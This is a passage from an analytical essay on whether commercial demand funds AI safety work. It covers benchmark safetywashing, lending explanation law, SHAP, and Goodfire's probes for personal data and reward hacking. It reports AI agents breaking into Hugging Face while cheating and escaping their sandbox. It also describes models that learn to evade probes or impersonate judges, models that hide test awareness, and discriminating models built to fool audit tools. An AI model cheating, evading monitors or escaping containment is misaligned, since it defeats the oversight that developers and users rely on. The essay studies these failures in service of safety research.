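| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
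| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

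About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. In their example, Google DeepMind reported its results on a set of questions as a safety result, although the test's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

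A high correlation suggests that a property will improve without special effort, so money for safety research would do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. The problems with negative correlations tend to get worse as the product gets better.

Comparing models from different companies weakens the method, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. That would produce a correlation even if the test measured something distinct from capability. It can't fully explain the result for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 70% among base models. The case against the oversight tests is less convincing. Researchers use the questions in QuALITY to find out whether a person or a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which a model's own score on the questions doesn't measure.

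A fairer way to test a technique is to start with one model, train two versions with the same amount of computing power, and use the technique on only one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for them. These conversations made up 5% of one version's reinforcement learning data, while the other version had only the standard data.

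The version with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests that were not part of its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a significant amount on three. It also did better on nine of ten tests of medical and mental-health advice, which customers would pay for. In another experiment, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests in other areas, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

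This result is the best evidence so far for a negative alignment tax in current models. A difference in model size or computing power can't explain it, and the same small change improved both the product and its behaviour. However, OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with internal tests, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would also have scored well.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between two tests was about 0.11, so a good score on one test is little help in predicting scores on the others. A company that publishes only a few results can easily choose flattering ones.

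### What companies choose to study

More than 60% of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about human feedback or interpretability. Another 13% were about making models reliable in unusual situations, and 11% were about safety evaluations. Honesty and power-seeking each accounted for 4%. Removing dangerous knowledge from models accounted for 3%, as did "safety by design", which looks for fundamentally safer alternatives to current AI.

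Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each area of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three to some extent. Research on reliability opens up markets such as surgery and driverless cars, where mistakes can do serious harm. Research on power-seeking may make products less useful, because limiting how persistently an AI agent pursues its goals could make it worse at tasks such as managing a supply chain.

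From these incentives they predicted which neglected areas would stay neglected. They expected more company research on honesty, power-seeking, removing dangerous knowledge and containing models that developers cannot trust. They expected little change in three areas:

- **Demonstrations of misaligned behaviour.** These can alarm the public and encourage regulation. If a company has documented a flaw in its own models, a court may also be more likely to find it negligent.
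- **Interactions between AI systems.** When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is responsible, so no company has much reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design.** This research is slow and would do little for the models that companies sell now.

The OpenAI study is a counterexample to the first prediction. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give inaccurate and unsafe medical answers, to see whether their good behaviour elsewhere would survive. The version with the extra conversations held up better than the version without them. The idea for the project came partly from earlier experiments in which models that learned one kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to misbehave in many other ways. The researchers reasoned that good behaviour might spread in the same way.

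Research on how models go wrong has no obvious commercial value, but a single study shows how it can gain some by leading to a better way to train models. One study isn't enough to show that the industry's priorities have changed. Safety by design is less likely to gain commercial value this way because it aims to replace the kind of model these companies sell.

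## Products that cannot be sold without explanations

Some businesses can't use an AI system unless it provides reasons for its decisions, because the law requires them to give those reasons to others. The clearest case is consumer lending in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons, at least on request.

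The duty to explain falls on the lender even when another company built the scoring software, so lenders make explanations a condition of purchase. This demand has funded some research. In 2019, Zest AI, which sells credit-scoring models to lenders, published *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, which describes a method for measuring how much each factor contributed to a decision when the score combines several kinds of model.

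### What US lenders must disclose

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), concluded that lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons even when the lenders' algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the circular only interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, which both still require reasons.

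Many lenders pick their reasons for refusing credit from a checklist on the CFPB's sample forms. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), this is enough only if the reasons are specific and were the main ones for that refusal. The CFPB does not appear to have withdrawn this circular.

The Bureau did change other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, with a final rule titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. A guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), describes three changes, none of them to refusal notices. The most important removes "disparate impact", the principle that a lending practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Greenberg Traurig warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law. The rule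 took effect on July 21, and lenders still have a legal reason to buy explanations but have lost a federal reason to buy tests for unintended bias.

The notice doesn't have to contain much. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant.

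### How to divide a refusal among its causes

The simplest credit score multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed number of points and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent of each other, the contribution of each one is

w(x − average)

where x is the applicant's value, "average" is the value for a typical applicant, and w is the number of points per unit. Here is an invented refusal:

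| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −40 | −60 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 0.5 | 0.3 | −100 | −20 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 10 | +2 | −12 |

The contributions add up to −92. If the average applicant scores 700, this one scores 608, and a lender with a cutoff of 650 refuses the loan. The notice would list missed payments as the main reason. The applicant would have scored 688 and got the loan without the missed payments, but would have scored only 640 with them, even if the debt ratio and credit history had been average.

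The answer depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with all applicants, as in the table, or with those who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. Suppose the second group averages 1.5 missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.45 and 16 years of history, for a score of 657. The contributions are now −20, −5 and −24, so the main reason for the refusal becomes a short credit history. Both notices would be accurate, even though they give different main reasons for the same applicant and model.

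### Shapley values

The formula stops working when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose that missed payments alone would lower an applicant's score by 30 points and high debt alone would lower it by 10, but the two together lower it by 80, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. Somebody has to decide how to split the extra 40 points between the two.

The economist Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in 1953, when he asked how the members of a team should share what they earn together. Applied to the loan, his method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

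- If missed payments come first, they account for 30 points and debt for the remaining 50.
- If debt comes first, it accounts for 10 points and missed payments for the remaining 70.

The average is 50 points for missed payments and 30 for debt, which together make 80. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected score given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is how much adding input i to S changes the expected score, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the simple score above, the result is again w(x − average).

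Shapley values always add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. An input that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal values. Shapley values are the only method that has all these properties and also ensures that the values for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this result to justify SHAP, now one of the most common explanation tools.

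An exact calculation is often too slow, since 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the result or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. It is harder to decide what should replace an input that is left out. The software can use values from other applicants, but this creates people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Or it can use values that are likely given the applicant's other details, but then it can attribute part of the decision to an input that the model doesn't use, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. The two methods can give opposite answers about whether a model used somebody's age, which may be the question in a discrimination case.

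### Are the explanations faithful, stable and useful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how a dishonest company could defeat SHAP and LIME, another popular tool. Both tools test the model on many altered versions of an applicant, which often look unlike any real person. The researchers built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered case. One model, which used German loan data, decided purely by gender, but the tools often identified an irrelevant input as the cause.

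Even honest companies can struggle to give reliable explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) applied six explanation methods to four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to settle these disagreements and often chose a favourite method. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) found that tiny changes to an input could change the explanation a lot even when the prediction hardly changed. Two nearly identical applicants might therefore get different reasons.

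*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model will respond if an input changes. This limits what a better version of SHAP could achieve. A refused applicant usually wants that prediction, and testing the change directly on the model is a better way to get it and requires no theory of explanation.

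Explanations can also harm users' judgment. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who saw how a simple model calculated its answer were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

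Any company that hopes to fund better research by selling explanations faces a problem. A loan officer will be satisfied if he or she finds them convincing, and neither the officer nor the applicant can easily tell whether the explanations are faithful.

### Hiring

U.S. law would create less demand for explanations from Ho's recruiting company than it does for explanations from a credit scorer. The CFPB notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including an employer, to give notice. But that notice mainly tells a rejected candidate which agency supplied the report and how to dispute it, and the employer doesn't have to explain its decision.

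New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit that compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. An auditor can do this from a table of outcomes, without knowing why the tool rejected a particular person. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have needed one, since the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that their tool isn't covered.

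An employer may still want explanations to protect itself against discrimination suits. But this is a commercial preference, and a cheaper competitor that offers only an audit could win the contract.

### Europe's existing duties

European law imposes broader duties to explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case, as described by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), began when a phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then failed to explain the assessment properly.

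In *C-203/22* (2025), the EU's highest court (CJEU) held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit scoring company had actually applied. The company did not have to hand over its algorithm (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by rerunning the model with different data.

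The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made without human involvement. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states seemed to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their position but the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The existing rules apply until the two agree on a text.

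### The postponed duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses affected. Suppliers must design these systems so that the businesses using them can interpret their output and people can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, now have until December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The official reason was that technical standards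 and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

It is unclear when one relevant right begins to apply. Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The amendment doesn't name Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the amendment does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

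A 16-month delay could put a startup that planned to sell explanations to European employers out of business. If it spends €200,000 a month and had expected sales from the deadline to cover this, it needs another €3.2 million to survive. A large software company can wait. Research that a company began in summer 2026 purely to meet the new duties can no longer pay off within a year, so it went from a possible alignment windfall to an alignment tax. Customers have also learned that deadlines can move, so some will probably put off buying until the last moment.

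Some of the demand may never arrive. The European Union exempts high-risk systems already on sale before the new date unless their design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. If a safety improvement counted as a significant change, the company would have a reason not to make it. Few AI products stay the same for long, so the exemption may matter less in practice than it would for a lift or a boiler.

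A startup is safer selling to American lenders, whose duty to give reasons already applies, and treating Europe as a later market.

### Would selling explanations advance alignment?

A lender can use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which contestants were supposed to build a complicated credit model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a transparent model that was about as accurate as the best complicated ones. This approach is good for borrowers, but it contributes little to aligning large neural networks because it doesn't use them.

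Companies that use complicated models can buy SHAP-style explanations, which relate a model's inputs to its output. "Debts too high for income" could be the correct reason for refusing credit whether the score came from a short formula or a network with a trillion parameters. Alignment researchers want to know other things about the network, such as whether it is pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend, or would behave differently if it appeared that nobody was checking. Lenders don't have to answer these questions in a refusal notice.

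Large language models widen the gap because they can write their own reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, but a lender or employer that relies on a newer one would need evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones.

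The most promising link to alignment is in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job applicants. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between races or sexes. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Instructions not to discriminate didn't reliably fix it, but changing the models' internal activity reduced the gap to below 2.5%.

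Here a recruiting company would have had a practical use for research on a model's internals, much as Ho hoped. But a test of outcomes across groups revealed the bias, and the explanations would have satisfied a customer who never ran that test. An employer worried about lawsuits would pay to remove the bias even if the law required no explanation.

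## Selling tools that look inside AI models

Goodfire, the interpretability company that Eric Ho co-founded in 2024, sells the kind of software and research that reduced bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. Investors have put more than $200 million into the company, so it is a good test of whether interpretability can pay for itself.

### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first product was a general tool for developers. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an interface for working directly with a model's internal activity. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists three uses for Ember: discovering what a model has learned, shaping its behaviour and improving its performance.

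Goodfire also sends its engineers to work on customers' models. These projects can easily cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer. A business that sells its engineers' time can grow only as fast as it hires them, which is one reason to sell software as well.

Goodfire built its Silico software for its own researchers and then decided to sell it. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. Businesses pay $1,000 a month for each user. In October 2026, Goodfire also began selling monitoring through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses.

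Goodfire's prices are easier to find than its revenue. In February 2026, it announced $150 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, but gave no sales figure. Investors provide funding in exchange for a share of a company, hoping the share will be worth more later. The valuation is the price of that share scaled up to the whole company, so a startup can have both funding and a valuation without any paying customers.

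If Goodfire spent the $150 million over three years, it would need $50 million a year in revenue to replace it. That is about 4,200 Silico users or fifty projects at $1 million each, not counting the cost of serving those customers. Fifty projects seems possible for a company whose partners already include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. But until Goodfire publishes its sales, outsiders can't tell how much of its research funding comes from customers and how much from investors.

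Some investors may want the research for its own sake. Anthropic joined the $50 million round in April 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

### The Rakuten filter

The best-documented example of a customer using Goodfire's research is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan. People sometimes include personal details in messages to Rakuten's AI agent, and Rakuten wanted a filter to remove these before it processed the messages further. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and missing a personal detail was worse than flagging something harmless. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train the filter on real messages.

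Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the filter works:

1. A small side model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model that answers the user.
2. At a middle layer, the side model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Any one of these numbers usually plays a part in many concepts.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that Goodfire trained on ordinary English and Japanese text, converts this list into a longer one of 32,768 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number in the longer list corresponds to one recognisable concept.
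4. A classifier uses the longer list to decide whether the token is part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

In symbols, the third step is

z = TopK(W·h)

where h is the original list, W is a matrix that the autoencoder has learned, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

The last step uses a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept or behaviour from a model's internal activity. A simpler probe skips the autoencoder and works directly from h.

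A language model wrote all the training examples, and Goodfire tested the probes on real messages. The simpler probes found a much smaller share of the personal details in real messages than in artificial ones. The drop was much smaller for the probes with the autoencoder. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had mostly found that autoencoders didn't help with practical tasks. A team at Google DeepMind had made them a lower research priority. Goodfire suspects that the unusually large difference between artificial and real messages contributed to its result, as did the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't handle well. In tests with only English text, the autoencoder gave no advantage.

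Goodfire reports the filter's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of personal details that it finds) with precision (the share of its alerts that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter scored 96%. The same side model scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the personal details. Larger language models could match the filter when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Both models are now old, and prices have changed.

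The gap between 96% and 51% overstates the value of interpretability here, because the filter had learned from examples of the task, whereas the side model had only instructions. Goodfire also made a fairer comparison by training DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same examples without studying any model's internals. DeBERTa found as many personal details as the filter when Goodfire counted only exact matches, and more when it also counted partial ones.

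The F1 score also doesn't show how often the filter missed personal details, the error Rakuten cared about most. A filter that never raised a false alarm could score 96% while missing nearly 8 in every 100 personal details.

Goodfire accepts that ordinary training is better for some customers. Its case for probes is that a company can keep adding them. Once the side model is running, another probe costs almost nothing to run and doesn't affect the existing ones, while a retrained model might get worse at its old tasks. A company would therefore save much more with dozens of rules to enforce than with one.

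Rakuten deployed the filter, which Goodfire calls the first known business application of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard for language models. The filter checks text cheaply by using the internal activity of a side model, and doesn't look inside the model that serves Rakuten's customers. If that main model were deceiving its users, the filter wouldn't detect it unless the deception involved personal information such as a phone number.

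### Probes for cheating, and the false alarms they raise

Goodfire has since used probes on reward hacking, a problem much closer to alignment. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing it as its developers intended, for example by copying the answers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

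The simplest way to build a probe that detects cheating is to record a model's internal activity on examples of cheating and of honest behavior, then subtract the honest average from the cheating average. The result is a direction, v, and the probe scores new activity h by computing the dot product v·h. Suppose a model had only three neurons, with average activity of (0.8, 0, 0.4) when cheating and (0.2, 0, 0.1) when honest. Then v is (0.6, 0, 0.3), so the middle neuron doesn't affect the score. New activity of (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) would score 0.54, and (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) would score 0.15, so the model was probably cheating in the first case.

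Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found such a direction using simple artificial examples of code. The researchers checked what it meant by searching internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and badly at everything else. Probes for this direction caught cheating that other language models had missed when reading the model's written reasoning. The probes also worked well on tasks unlike their training examples.

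Goodfire's work for Rakuten is the best evidence that its commercial work transfers to alignment. Rakuten needed a probe trained on artificial examples that worked on real ones. A developer watching for a rare kind of misbehaviour needs the same thing.

How useful such a probe is depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones. This is what happens over 100,000 sessions:

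| Share of sessions that are bad | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | about 8,700 | 1% |
| 1% | 940 | about 8,600 | 10% |
| 50% | 47,000 | about 4,400 | 92% |

The last row may be the realistic one for training. Goodfire tested three leading open-weight models on three common sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. At rates that high, a developer could trust most of the alerts and fix the tasks that encourage cheating.

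A business that monitors its everyday use of AI is probably nearer the top of the table. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes how the data company checked its employees' AI agents with a detector that reads the agents' recorded actions instead of their internals. Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 as dangerous, while 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

A probe with this many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the 1% case, it reduces 100,000 sessions to about 9,600, which a slower, more expensive language model can check. The customer pays for about a tenth as many expensive checks, but the probe misses 6% of the bad sessions, so the language model never checks them. OpenAI's own monitoring also works in stages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*,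 probes run first, then models review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and then agents investigate the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

A probe sold as a first check competes mainly on price. The customer wants the cheapest check that misses little, and has no reason to care whether it uses interpretability or another method.

### Training a model on its internal signals

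Goodfire's most ambitious product idea is to use probes during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it solved the problem or cheated. In November 2026, Goodfire published experiments in which it lowered the reward when a probe detected cheating.

Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, in *TIME*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models number puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Models given ordinary training learned to open it almost every time, while those trained with the penalty almost never did.

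The researchers then gave the same models chess problems, again with the answers available. The results come from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026):

| Model | Looked at the answers | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| After training with the penalty | at most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

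The penalty taught the models something more general than leaving one file alone. It also made them better at chess problems than they were at the start, an improvement a customer would pay for. Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated did not reliably stop the cheating.

Goodfire had earlier used a similar method to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. Both results could become alignment windfalls, because a company that trains models would buy such methods just to improve its product. But the models in the November experiments were about 1/300th the size of the most capable ones, and nobody has shown that the method works on the complicated tasks that frontier developers use in training.

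Many safety researchers dislike the idea of training on internal signals at all. A model penalized when a probe detects cheating can earn more reward either by stopping or by cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the developer loses the cheating signal without knowing it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with other kinds of monitor in which this happened. Models trained against a language model judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, or to impersonate the judge.

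Probes can fail in the same way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple probes, which averaged a model's activity over its whole response or used only the activity at the end, were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. The researchers had to switch to a design that picks out the most suspicious parts of a response.

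Goodfire replies that the signal usually moves and can be found again. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could recover a pattern, and that more sophisticated statistical tools could help where this failed. Goodfire's founders had taken the worry seriously before, agreeing in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research.

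The reply works for the puzzles, but it is weaker for the behaviour that safety researchers fear most, which is a model learning to hide a plan from its developers. Recalibrating a probe requires fresh examples of known cheating. These are easy to get with the puzzles, because the computer records whether the model opened the file. There might be no such record of a hidden plan, and the developers would then have nothing to recalibrate the probe with.

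One partial solution is to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking. Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from the cheating it was caught at, but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they then removed. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though only in small models with simple monitors.

The disagreement matters commercially because Goodfire sells both training and monitoring. If training on probes made later probes less reliable, the training product would undermine the monitoring product. A customer who saw the cheating rate fall to zero would be pleased whether or not the probes had become less reliable.

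### Do customers pay for understanding?

Rakuten needed a cheap, accurate filter, and its contract did not require anyone to understand how a language model represents a phone number. Goodfire says autoencoders help here too, because a person can inspect the concepts a probe relies on and check that they make sense. This is an advantage, but Goodfire did not report those checks for Rakuten, and Rakuten bought the filter without them.

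Customers in science have more reason to want to understand how a model works. Prima Mente, a biology company, built a model that analyses chemical markers on DNA. Goodfire studied the model's internals and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. The model could already make predictions, and the researchers wanted to know what they were based on, so a cheap classifier would not have been a substitute. Goodfire has done similar work with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It also reports that using a model's internals to guide the design of new materials produced about 30% more viable candidates.

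Science is the clearest case in which customers need new interpretability research, because each new model may contain something nobody knows yet. This work could also pay well if drug companies start to see these methods as a source of discoveries.

The link to alignment is looser. Better methods for finding concepts in a DNA model may also work on a language model, and the same people can do both. But DNA models don't try to mislead the people studying them, so a scientific customer will never pay to find out whether the methods work on a model that does. If science earned ten times as much as safety, Goodfire would also be under pressure to move its best researchers to science. Because it is a public benefit corporation, it could resist that pressure, but it wouldn't be required to.

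Some of Goodfire's research has no obvious product. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had moved there from OpenAI, published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. A neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars is a well-known example of their messiness, but Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects. He notes that it also responds to cats' faces but not to a dobermann's. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

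Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires with others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but says the before-and-after percentages measure different things.

No customer had commissioned this essay, but it had commercial consequences. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. At least one frontier developer was apparently willing to pay to understand AI models, though interest in buying a company is different from steady demand for its research.

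### Will developers build their own?

A probe needs access to a model's internal activity. A business that rents a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 sees only the model's text output, so it can't attach a probe to that model. Goodfire can sell such a business a side model, as it did to Rakuten. The possible customers for tools that examine the main model are companies that train models or run open-weight ones.

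The largest developers already do much of this work themselves. Google built its own probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Anthropic uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, and OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs with the layered system described above. OpenAI tested that system by replaying the Hugging Face break-in, and it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment. In the original incident, the agents took more than 30 further hours to breach Hugging Face.

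Anthropic also invents interpretability methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in plain English, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the relevant information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

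Developers often publish these methods, which makes it harder for a company to sell similar ones. Anthropic released the code for its plain-English descriptions, along with trained versions for popular open models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* took its probe design from Google's researchers. Anthropic also described the Jacobian lens, a method that shows which words a model is likely to write before it writes them, and Fireworks AI applied it to two open models without Goodfire's help. Fireworks, like Baseten, runs models for other businesses, so it might otherwise have been a Goodfire customer.

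Goodfire publishes its research freely too. Ho told Booth that "the more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform". On this view, the published methods attract customers, who pay for software that makes the methods work on very large models without a specialist team. Many software companies make money this way. But it also means Goodfire could keep improving Silico with other people's published research if it stopped doing its own.

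OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is the best evidence that a developer with its own probes may still want outside help. Over the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to understand the security breaches, OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's leaders reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its tools to several developers.

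In November, Goodfire and OpenAI agreed that Goodfire's researchers would work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI presented this as part of an independent assessment programme that also includes groups such as METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thought the Goodfire arrangement looked more like contract work, since the main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

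This kind of contract work may be the better outcome for safety. It gives interpretability researchers access to the most capable models while they are still in training, which Rakuten could not have offered, and the developer has a practical reason to act on what the researchers find. But it leaves Goodfire dependent on a few very large customers, each of which could hire its own similar team.

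## Products that depend on scalable oversight

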